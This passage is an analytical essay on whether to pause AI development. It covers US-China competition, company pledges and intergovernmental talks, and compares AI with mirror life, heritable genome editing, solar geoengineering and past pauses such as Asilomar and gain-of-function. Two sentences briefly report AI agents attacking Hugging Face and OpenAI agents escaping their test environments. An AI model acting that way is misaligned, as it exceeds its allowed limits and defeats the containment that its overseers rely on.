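Algorithmic research is the hardest to monitor, because a researcher can develop an idea with a small experiment and carry it away in her head. Anthropic delayed its next large training run from November to January, but Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A foreign government might have been able to confirm that the large run hadn't started, but it could hardly have measured the progress the company was making without it.

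Inspections also create a security risk. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who can confirm that a cluster isn't training a new model may also learn how to build one, or where to attack. Gan's monitoring costs don't include this risk.

### How far ahead is the United States?

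ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese AI about six to seven months behind American AI, which is within the AI Futures Project's range of four to eight months. It estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't follow American ones so closely. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, thinks China is probably "many years behind" in making its own advanced chips, which would limit how fast it could advance without American help.

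On these figures, the United States could pause alone for perhaps a year before China caught up, so a prudent government would pause for less time to keep some of its lead. American companies are usually much closer to one another than to China, so a company that paused alone would be caught sooner.

Slowing down would reduce the American lead less than stopping would. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream, because they train on the outputs of American models (*distillation*) and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. ChinaTalk therefore concludes that limiting American companies' computing power, or their use of AI to automate research, would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

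Delaying the release of finished models might shrink the American lead even less. If distillation and similar methods give Chinese companies six months of progress, and American companies hold back each model for an extra six months, the gap between the best models may hardly change. The delay would leave more time for testing, but it wouldn't slow recursive self-improvement.

In Gan's model, a leader that slows down can also stay ahead. At full speed, the leader puts half its computing power into capability research. It could cut that share to 0.85% without being overtaken, although its lead would be almost zero by the end. It could gain more time by protecting its methods. Halving their diffusion to the follower lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, lengthens it only to 13.3.

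### What companies and governments have agreed

Companies have found it hard to promise a pause on their own. In February 2026 Anthropic removed a pledge to pause from its safety policy. By September Amodei was calling for the whole industry to slow down, with safety standards shared among companies in democratic countries and, eventually, international agreements. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported him. Amodei now argues that only a law can make everyone comply.

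The American government wants to keep its lead. Bessent says the country's AI companies "are our shield against SI" ("super intelligence", the administration's name for AI), according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). His argument is strongest for cyberattacks, since a better model may find and fix flaws before a foreign one can exploit them. It doesn't cover accidents in the country's own laboratories, and an American company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

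Leading American companies also signed a White House accord in September, but it is voluntary, so it doesn't oblige them to slow down. Some members of Congress want much stricter measures. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

China's government dismissed the September proposals as "fear-mongering". Many in China saw them as an attempt to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Senior Chinese experts were no more enthusiastic by December. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* quotes Gao Wen, a government adviser on AI strategy, as saying "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals.

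Yet Chinese officials take some of the risks seriously. White reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described AI as a potential threat to the Communist Party. Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen on November 19 that their countries should coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

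So far the two governments have agreed to talk. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi approved a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Bessent expects the wider dialogue to include sharing methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, he said the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the meeting includes this.

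It is unclear how much of this is working. Free Press Journal reports that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, don't appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. The United States had tightened its chip rules three days before the presidents met, and China objected.

None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI, but the two countries could still prepare for one that does. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggests that they agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they must report. Governments that can't agree on this are unlikely to agree on what counts as a forbidden training run.

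### Who gains from a slowdown?

Many people suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown to protect their position. Gong says that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful figures with vested interests. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supports independent evaluators but warns that "a handful of entities" must not control the technology. Amodei also published his second essay 11 days after Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing, and that timing invites suspicion.

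The companies can reply that slowing down costs them money. Altman says OpenAI has slowed its internal development and that this has put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from building more capable models to safety, security and compliance, and is moving more than 100 other employees. A limit that applies only to the most capable models also restricts the leaders first, while smaller companies can keep catching up.

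This reply works well for limits on the frontier, but less well for the rest of Amodei's programme. Audits, embedded evaluators and a risk assessment before every training run are easier for a company with billions of dollars to afford. If those rules applied to every developer, they could keep new competitors out. Congress could reduce the problem by exempting companies whose models are well below the frontier.

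Whether a pause between countries would be unfair to the one that is behind depends on what the agreement freezes. In Gan's joint pause, both countries stop where they are, so the leader keeps its lead, and Chinese officials have good reason to object. A fixed ceiling on capability would be fairer because the follower could keep developing until it reached the same level. But that would give up the American lead, which Trump and Bessent want to keep, and Amodei has written that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. Washington is therefore less likely to accept a ceiling, even though it would better address China's objection.

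## Does the argument apply to every fast-moving technology?

None of the argument's five premises is specific to AI, so if they are sound, they should hold for anything that improves fast enough. If the argument also justified pausing cheap solar panels, there would be something wrong with it.

### Is speed enough, and is it needed?

DNA sequencing has at times improved faster than AI. The US National Human Genome Research Institute put the cost of sequencing one human genome at about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, a halving roughly every 14 months. In the year from October 2007, as laboratories switched to a new kind of machine, the cost fell about 20-fold, halving more often than every three months. Cheap sequencing has harmed some people, who lost control of their genetic data or learned unwelcome facts about their parentage. But it has mostly brought better diagnoses and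 quicker identification of new viruses, and it is hard to see what harm a pause in 2007 would have prevented.

Solar panels are another technology that has improved quickly and been largely benign. Adjusted for inflation, a watt of capacity cost more than $100 in the mid-1970s and less than 40 cents by 2019. In the 2010s the price fell by about 90%, halving about every three years.

Greenhouse gases show the opposite combination. Carbon dioxide has risen from about 280 parts per million of the air before industrialisation to more than 420 now. Its concentration grows by about 0.6% a year, a rate at which it would take more than a century to double. Yet the Earth had warmed by 1.4°C by 2025 and is on course for around 2°C by 2050, according to POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing for the UK Parliament. The slow pace gave scientists decades to foresee the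 warming, and they did. Governments signed a climate convention in 1992, but concentrations are still rising at record rates, as LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering* notes.

Speed is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for serious danger. The climate case also shows that people can foresee a danger and still not respond, which is a concern for anyone who expects a pause to work mainly by letting people see further ahead.

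### What has to go with speed

Fast progress is a reason to stop only in combination with other properties. One is that the harm is irreversible, or nearly so. If a popular solar panel turns out to leak lead, the manufacturer can change the design and recall the panels already sold, even if rapid sales have made the recall bigger.

Global reach matters because a harm that hits every country at once leaves no unaffected country to learn from the mistake, help repair it and give others an example to copy. Around 1960, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 babies. The United States largely escaped because an American regulator had refused to approve the drug without better evidence, and other countries could then see what stricter rules achieved.

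Regulators fall behind when advances that need a new response arrive faster than they can respond. A regulator who takes two years to deal with each advance can keep up if one arrives every three years, but if one arrives every six months, her backlog grows by three every two years. DNA sequencing didn't cause this problem even when its price was halving every few months, because a law on genetic privacy covers a $500 genome as well as a $5,000 one.

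A good AI model can help to build the next one, and this self-acceleration shortens the time between advances. Cheap solar power, by contrast, does little to help engineers design a better panel.

Physical limits can slow the spread of a technology that improves quickly. Somebody has to manufacture, ship and install every solar panel, but a colony of bacteria that doubles daily grows a billion-fold in a month without anyone's help.

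It also matters whether people can contain a trial, because a small trial is safer than using the technology widely only if the damage stays small too.

Only response time and self-acceleration have much to do with speed. The other properties determine how bad it is to respond too late. Every "yes" in the table strengthens the case for restraint.

| Property | AI | Mirror-image bacteria | Heritable genome editing | Solar geoengineering |
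|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible harm | Possibly | Yes, if they spread | Yes for the child, largely for descendants | Mostly no, but a sudden stop is dangerous |
| Global reach | Yes | Yes | Only over many generations | Yes |
| Advances outpace the response | Yes | Not yet | Partly | Not yet |
| Self-acceleration | Partly | No | No | No |
| Few physical limits on spread | Partly | Yes | No | No |
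| Trials that people can't contain | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, once a child is born | Only large ones |

AI is the only one of the four technologies that clearly meets the speed criterion. New models arrive every few months while laws take years, and AI now does some of the research that produces new models. Nobody can recall a model once copies are on the internet, but running the strongest models takes scarce chips, which limits how far they can spread. Most AI trials stay inside the environments developers set up for them, though OpenAI's agents got out of theirs in July.

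### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules are *chiral*, meaning they can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all its chiral molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, and evolution can't turn an existing organism into one, because it would have to reverse all of them at once.

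In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should make one. Some of them had hoped to do so themselves. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, reason as follows:

1. A mirror bacterium could live outside a laboratory. Common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, and these are plentiful in nature and inside the body.
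2. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might barely respond. In experiments, mirror proteins resist the cutting-up that normally prepares an immune response, and don't reliably trigger antibodies.
3. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it, and many predators and natural antibiotics might not harm it.
4. It could therefore cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through ecosystems for good. Mirror antibiotics or resistant crops would protect only a fraction of what was at risk, because nobody could deploy them across the whole natural world.

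Scientists could design a mirror bacterium to depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard. Even if it held, other people could remove it fairly easily once a working bacterium existed.

The argument against creating mirror life depends very little on how fast the technology is advancing. Adamala and colleagues put the ability to create it at least a decade away, and an article by Stanford (2024), where four of the 38 authors work, describes it as "far in the future". Their argument also doesn't depend on the consequences being unknown, because they believe they can foresee one of them well enough to act on it. Progress in making mirror molecules and synthetic cells matters mainly because it limits the time left to act.

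Gardiner's conditions for basing a decision on the worst case fit the proposal not to create mirror bacteria much better than they fit an AI pause. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the catastrophe's probability, but there is a detailed account of how it would happen. Mirror molecules may yield long-lasting medicines, but chemists can make them in other ways, so the bacteria would add little. And because mirror bacteria can't arise by themselves, not creating them removes the danger entirely, as long as everybody complies.

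Adamala and colleagues recommend that governments not permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that funders not pay for it, unless compelling evidence emerges that the danger is not extraordinary. They would also stop anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. Their proposal is a pause that evidence of lower danger could end. Researchers could look for that evidence without building the organism, for instance by studying how immune systems react to mirror molecules, so they could learn about the danger during the pause. Many AI researchers doubt that a pause in AI would allow the same kind of learning.

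The group has not softened its position since. Two of its members, writing for Think Global Health, repeat the warning and put mirror bacteria 10 to 30 years away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives the same range. John Glass, another member, has said that nearly everyone agrees that creating mirror life is a terrible idea, but *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) adds that preventing it is proving harder than people might expect.

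A strategy from the research organisation RAND, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, gives some reasons why mirror life is hard to prevent. The materials are available around the world, some scientists may reject the warnings, and there are few reliable early signs. Containment might also become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. That rules out the kind of adjustable limit Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend for other technologies, because the regulator would have no smaller accidents to learn from. RAND's researchers want the United States to begin by working with China on shared risk assessments.

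There is some scientific doubt about the threat. British government advisers have pointed out that reversed molecules might also make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. That may be true of bacteria that have to attach to a host's cells, but Adamala and colleagues are more worried about ones that enter through a cut or the gut wall and multiply. A full test would require making the organism, so some of this doubt will remain as long as no one makes it.

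### Heritable genome editing

Doctors already edit the genes of patients with sickle cell disease, whose children don't inherit the changes. When scientists edit an embryo, the resulting person may pass the changes on. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV, and he later went to prison for three years.

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists called for a worldwide moratorium on making gene-edited children. In *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, Lander, Baylis and colleagues said they did not want a permanent ban. They proposed a fixed period with no clinical use at all, after which each country would decide for itself but voluntarily commit to approving nothing until certain conditions were met, according to an extract published by the Center for Genetics and Society. They suggested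 that five years "might be appropriate", according to MIT Technology Review's *CRISPR experts are calling for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019). Governments could then approve particular uses after consulting the public and telling other countries, or decide that nobody should ever do it, according to The Transmitter's *Prominent scientists call for ban on human gene editing*.

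Their reasons, which BioEdge summarises, included psychological harm to the children, moral objections and unequal access. They also argued that a harmful edit would stay in the gene pool unless every carrier gave up having children or used genetic procedures to avoid passing it on. But the edit would spread very slowly. A person who carries it on one of the two copies of a gene has an even chance of passing it to each child, so carriers who have two children each would have, on average, one child who carries it. A thousand edited babies would lead to about a thousand carriers 25 years later. That would be serious for those families, but it would give everyone else a lot of time to respond.

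Faster progress has in some ways weakened the case for the moratorium. The original CRISPR tool cuts both strands of DNA, which in embryos can cause large unintended changes or even the loss of a whole chromosome. A newer method, base editing, changes a single letter of DNA. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) describes two studies that used base editing on human embryos with unprecedented precision. One biologist who considered embryo editing a non-starter six years earlier now thinks it may become possible.

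Rapid progress in alternative technologies strengthens the case for waiting. ISCT (2025), a society for cell and gene therapy, joined two other organisations in calling for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing, partly because of the "limited number of use cases amid rapidly advancing alternative therapies". If doctors will soon be able to treat a disease in the child, parents lose less by not editing the embryo. The organisations also cited the lack of safety evidence and ethical consensus. In November they rejected the claim that the technology is ready (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025).

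On the other side, the American company Origin Genomics is testing gene editors on cells from donated embryos. Its chief executive, Cathy Tie, argues in NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people have inherited diseases that editing could prevent in the next generation. Using edited embryos to make babies is illegal in the United States, and Hunt counts 70 countries that forbid it. Tie's figure overstates the need for editing, because most couples at risk can have their embryos tested and choose one without the mutation.

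A five-year moratorium from 2019 would have ended in 2024. The Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023) said that the conditions for heritable genome editing still hadn't been met. Here too, reaching a set date didn't mean the evidence was sufficient. Ten years may not be enough either. Laboratory work can show whether an edit is precise, but if the first carefully approved child were born in 2035, nobody would know how the edit affected a 60-year-old until 2095. That evidence can come only from trying heritable editing with consenting families, whose children can't themselves consent.

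### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, most likely by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. Volcanoes do this naturally. Mount Pinatubo's eruption in 1991 cooled the planet by about 0.5°C for a few years.

Academics led by Frank Biermann proposed an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering in 2022. Governments that joined would not fund the technology's development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents or deploy it. This is a ban, since it has no exit condition. Church (2026) makes the current case for it in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire*, on behalf of the Center for International Environmental Law, a campaign group. She argues that the effects are inherently unpredictable and that nobody can test them without prolonged, large-scale use, which would mean experimenting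 on the whole planet. African ministers and a growing number of Pacific island states support non-use. In April the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on deployment, which Church thinks doesn't go far enough.

Church is right about the limits of small trials. POST describes outdoor experiments that release between a kilogram and a ton of material, and intermediate ones that release up to 1,000 tonnes. Pinatubo released at least 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide. If cooling were proportional to the amount released, 1,000 tonnes would cool the Earth by about a thirty-thousandth of a degree, too little to distinguish from ordinary weather.

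However, small trials and better models can answer other questions. Dakota Gruener, who runs a non-profit that promotes this research, says in *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* (Roberts, 2026) that among the gaps in knowledge is a factor-of-two disagreement between scientists about the basic physics of the particles. A government would want that settled before making any decision about deployment, including whether to forbid it. The United Nations Environment Programme also asked for more research in May, though it concluded that the science does not support solar geoengineering as a climate solution. Church objects that research makes the technology look normal and helps to develop it.

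Critics of non-use can also point out that informal pressure has mainly restrained the researchers who publish their results. LatestLY reports that universities in Britain and Sweden cancelled planned experiments after public opposition, while the start-up Stardust Solutions raised $60 million and another, Make Sunsets, says it has launched 213 balloons of sulphur dioxide. A binding agreement might restrain the companies too.

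Speed plays almost no part in this dispute. From 2007 to 2025 the world spent about $340 million on the research, mostly on computer models, which is far less than it spent on AI. The harm is also easier to reverse than with the other technologies in the table, because the particles stay up for only 12 to 18 months. The exception is a sudden stop after years of heavy use. If spraying were offsetting 1°C of warming and that warming returned within five years, temperatures would rise about eight times as fast as POST's figures imply for the period to 2050.

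The danger comes more from politics. GSMinfo's *Вчені змоделювали, що буде, якщо людство спробує охолодити Землю* describes a simulated negotiation at Queen Mary University of London. The American and Chinese teams refused rules that might limit their own research, and each left convinced that the other had secret programmes, though some of their suspicions were unfounded. One exercise can't predict what governments would do, but it suggests that a slow-moving technology can also start a race between countries.

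### Would it have stopped electricity and vaccines?

A common objection is that the argument would also have justified pausing technologies that proved hugely beneficial. In 1880 nobody could foresee the consequences of electricity, some of them might have been terrible, and inventors were moving fast. A pause on those grounds would have delayed electric light, refrigeration and most of modern medicine. By common estimates, smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century, so mistakenly stopping vaccination for a decade would itself have been a catastrophe.

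The objection defeats any version of the argument that rests only on speed and ignorance. The best reply is that the argument also requires the other properties, and that electricity and early vaccines lacked most of them. Electricity killed people and started fires, but in particular buildings, where others could see what had gone wrong and insulate the wires. It also spread only as fast as workers could lay cables. Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, and about half of American homes still had no electricity in 1925. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine on one boy in 1796 and could have stopped if the boy had died.

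People at the time could have checked most of this. For example, they could see that electricity travels along wires without predicting the computer. Among well-known vaccines, only the oral polio vaccine has a troubling entry in the table. It contains a weakened live virus that occasionally spreads and regains the power to paralyse. Health authorities responded by monitoring outbreaks and, in 2016, withdrawing part of the vaccine, but few people would say they should never have used it.

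The reply's test can miss serious harms, though. A test narrow enough to let electricity through would also have let coal through. An inspector in 1800 would have seen smoky towns and mining accidents, which were local and slow, and would have had no reason to suspect global and lasting harm. The test can also raise false alarms. It would have flagged recombinant DNA in the 1970s, which turned out to be much safer than its first researchers feared. Knowing which properties matter makes mistakes rarer, but people still have to judge a technology before they know its effects.

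### The vulnerable world

The most general form of the worry is about technologies nobody has thought of yet. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't un-invent a technology, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black ball so far by luck rather than care.

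Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this as a world where governments can't reliably prevent small groups from committing terrible crimes, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy everything. Devastation means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that global output falls by more than half for over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

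He describes four ways in which the world could be vulnerable:

- *Easy nukes.* Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are sure to cause it. Imagine that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, metal and a battery.
- *Safe first strike.* Powerful states have the means to devastate civilisation and a strong incentive to use them, for example because whoever attacks first survives.
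- *Worse global warming.* Huge numbers of people each gain from doing something slightly harmful, and the combined harm is devastating.
- *Surprising strangelets.* A technology has a hidden flaw that causes disaster by accident. (Strangelets are hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves.)

Hidden flaws do occur. Before an American bomb test in 1954, physicists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

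None of these vulnerabilities requires fast progress. Suppose each of the next 1,000 major inventions has a one in 1,000 chance of being a black ball. The chance that at least one of them is a black ball is then about 63%, whether the inventions take 50 years or 500. Slowing down postpones the disaster, but prevents it only if people use the extra time to become less vulnerable.

Bostrom therefore rejects a general halt to technology, which he considers unrealistic and an existential catastrophe in itself. He prefers to avoid developing particular technologies, such as laser enrichment of uranium, which might make nuclear power slightly cheaper but nuclear weapons much easier to build. He would also hesitate to speed up machines that write DNA, although machines that read it have become cheap without causing much trouble. Distinguishing between technologies in this way answers the objection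 about electricity better than any general rule about the pace of progress.

Bostrom says there could be only hours or days between a danger becoming obvious and the last moment to act, and that moment could even pass before the danger is obvious, while international agreements often take decades. He infers that if the world is vulnerable, governments would need to build their defences before they knew what they were defending against. For the easy-nukes case, this could mean constant surveillance of everyone, with cameras and microphones worn around their necks. He calculates that at $140 a person per year, this would cost less than 1% of the world's output. He acknowledges that such a system could serve a tyrant, and takes no position on whether to build it.

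The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had yet to see data showing that small groups can do more and more damage. He added that reasoning from extreme and unlikely cases tends to produce bad policy, citing the lawyers' saying that "bad cases make bad law". AI models have since learned to find thousands of serious software flaws, which is a rapid rise in the ability to do damage, though not yet the record of actual harm that Hanson asked for. His warning about extreme cases applies most strongly to worldwide surveillance, which would burden everybody to guard against an invention that nobody can describe. It applies much less to a ban on a single organism when scientists have described its danger in detail and found that little benefit would be lost.

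## What have actual pauses achieved?

Scientists, governments and companies have paused work on a technology because they feared it was advancing faster than their understanding of it. Three cases come from biology: recombinant DNA in the 1970s, genetically modified crops in Europe around 2000, and experiments that make viruses more dangerous in the 2010s. The fourth is a series of partial pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. The cases can be compared by what prompted the pause, what people did with the time, what had to happen before work resumed, who actually stopped, and what changed afterwards.

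### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned him to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped and colonised people. Berg couldn't rule out that this would spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment.

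By 1973 the method had become so simple that many laboratories would soon be able to use it. On July 26, 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would copy the DNA of animal viruses, including tumour viruses, inside bacteria. The pause was to last until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found a way to stop the new molecules from spreading. The signatories also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write guidelines and called for an international meeting early the next year.

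As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. Compliance was easier than it would be with AI because few groups had the skills, most depended on public money, and the signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the method and were giving up experiments of their own. The letter also left most of molecular biology unrestricted. Still, the field had some commercial interests, since Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause.

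About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California from February 24 to 27, 1975. They agreed that most work on recombinant DNA could resume after a strict pause of seven months, if researchers matched the precautions to the estimated risk. Low-risk experiments would need only ordinary laboratory care, and high-risk ones would need sealed rooms. The more dangerous experiments would also use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, would stay off limits.

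The NIH issued guidelines based on these ideas on June 23, 1976, with four levels of physical containment from P1 to P4. The guidelines bound only researchers with NIH funding, and companies followed them voluntarily. Some people thought they were too weak. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier work in July 1976 and lifted it the following February.

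During the seven-month pause, scientists found a way to do the experiments more safely but learned little about whether they were dangerous. That evidence came later, from experiments that the guidelines allowed. In one, government scientists working under maximum containment put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice. They reported in 1979 that the mice did not become infected. By then the NIH had begun to relax its guidelines, in a revision that took effect in January 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little special containment.

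The pause led to protections that made it safe to learn by doing. This depended on being able to contain a trial. If the bacteria in the polyoma experiment had been dangerous, they would have been inside a sealed laboratory.

The precautions made some research harder. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team from Harvard had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a British military laboratory because it needed P4 containment, the highest level. Genentech avoided the strictest rules by building the gene chemically, and announced that September that bacteria had made human insulin. Competition also tempted researchers to take shortcuts. In 1977 a team working on rat insulin at the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified, and destroyed the results when it realised the problem. American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria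 as a medicine in October 1982. It is hard to say how much the pause delayed it, but a seven-month stop can account for only a small part of the eight years between the start of the pause and approval.

Nobody has traced an outbreak to recombinant DNA research of this kind. Supporters of Asilomar consider this a success, while James Watson, who had signed the letter, later dismissed the alarm as needless. The safety record doesn't show who is right, because even if unrestricted work had carried a 5% chance of a serious outbreak, there would most likely have been none.

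### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism a new ability. The controversial ones make a dangerous virus spread more easily or cause worse disease, usually to learn which mutations to look for in nature. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass between ferrets through the air. On January 20, 2012, after an outcry, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. It lasted just over a year because governments needed more than 60 days to decide on the conditions for such work.

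The larger pause followed a series of accidents at American government laboratories in 2014. Dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, the agency sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. None of these accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment, but they showed that even good laboratories make mistakes, which matters far more if the virus can cause a pandemic.

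On October 17, 2014, the US government stopped funding experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. It asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily, but couldn't compel them or anyone abroad. The pause halted 21 projects, and the NIH later made exceptions for ten of them. Some of the exceptions were for work on MERS, which had been killing people since 2012. Researchers wanted to adapt the virus to mice so that they could test drugs and vaccines, and the definition of dangerous work covered these projects as well as the ones that worried people.

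The government used the pause for a review, in which an advisory board held public meetings and a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, wrote an assessment of the risks and benefits of about a thousand pages. The assessment mostly compared the risk from altered viruses with the risk from natural ones, because records of laboratory accidents were too poor to support reliable estimates of the absolute risk. A pause could have filled this gap, since counting accidents doesn't require anyone to make a more dangerous virus, though it does require laboratories to report them.

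The pause was to last until there was a new policy for deciding which experiments to fund. The board made its recommendations in May 2016, the White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework and ended the pause on December 19, 2017, after 38 months. Under the framework, a committee would review proposed experiments likely to create a more dangerous potential pandemic virus before the department funded them.

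This was a real change, but outsiders could see little of how it worked. The public learned from journalists in 2019 that the department had approved flu experiments by Kawaoka's and Fouchier's groups, and the department didn't publish the reviewers' reasoning. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the framework for not clearly defining "reasonably anticipated". Researchers and funders had to decide which proposals met that standard, so a vague definition could let dangerous work go unreviewed.

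The dispute continued, and disagreement over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory made it much more bitter. In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy, due to take effect a year later. On May 5, 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, Donald Trump signed an executive order to replace it. He ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended the funding at home until a new policy was ready. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to write the new policy. The office missed that deadline, September 2, 2025, while NIH staff had to work out which of dozens of existing projects the order covered.

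The 2014 pause lasted more than three years and included a careful review, and another pause on much the same work began less than eight years after it ended. The first pause may have prevented an accident, because the halted experiments could not leak a virus. But it didn't produce a rule that the next governments trusted, or the data that might have settled how strict the rule should be.

### Genetically modified crops

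European Union member states stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) crops after October 1998, although the EU never formally adopted a moratorium. Public anxiety had been growing since 1996, when unlabelled GM soybeans arrived from the United States and the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people. In May 1999 a laboratory study found that pollen from one type of GM maize could kill monarch butterfly caterpillars. The next month Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling GM products and tracing them from farm to shop.

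These five countries had enough votes to hold up approvals, so the companies that wanted to sell the crops had to comply. Crops approved earlier were unaffected, and Spanish farmers kept growing an insect-resistant GM maize. Farmers outside Europe also kept planting GM crops, and the worldwide area rose from about 28 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004, according to ISAAA, a group that promotes crop biotechnology.

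Politicians used the pause to make law rather than to study the crops. The new labelling and tracing rules applied from April 18, 2004, and on May 19 the European Commission approved imports of a GM sweet maize called Bt11. On paper, this pause had the clearest conditions for ending of any of these cases. The five governments had named the laws they wanted, anyone could see whether the EU had passed them, and approvals restarted a month after the rules came into force.

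In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization. Its panel, which reported on September 29, 2006, found that the EU had operated a general moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003, and that this had caused "undue delay" in breach of trade rules. It also ruled against bans that six member states had imposed on crops the EU had already approved, because the bans were not based on proper risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe. An informal pause can therefore break trade rules even if the worry behind it is reasonable, because the rules allow governments to take precautions but not to leave applications undecided for years.

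Estimates of the benefits lost depend on what people count. Demont, Wesseler and Tollens (2004) used option value to study sugar beet that tolerates weedkiller, and estimated that Europeans gave up benefits of about €169 million a year. That is roughly one euro per household, so they concluded that the moratorium was right if the average household would pay at least a euro a year to avoid possible irreversible damage to the environment. This is a good way to judge a pause because it shows how worried people must be about the damage for the pause to be worth its cost. The figure is probably too high for the years of the moratorium, since American farmers didn't plant such beet widely until 2008.

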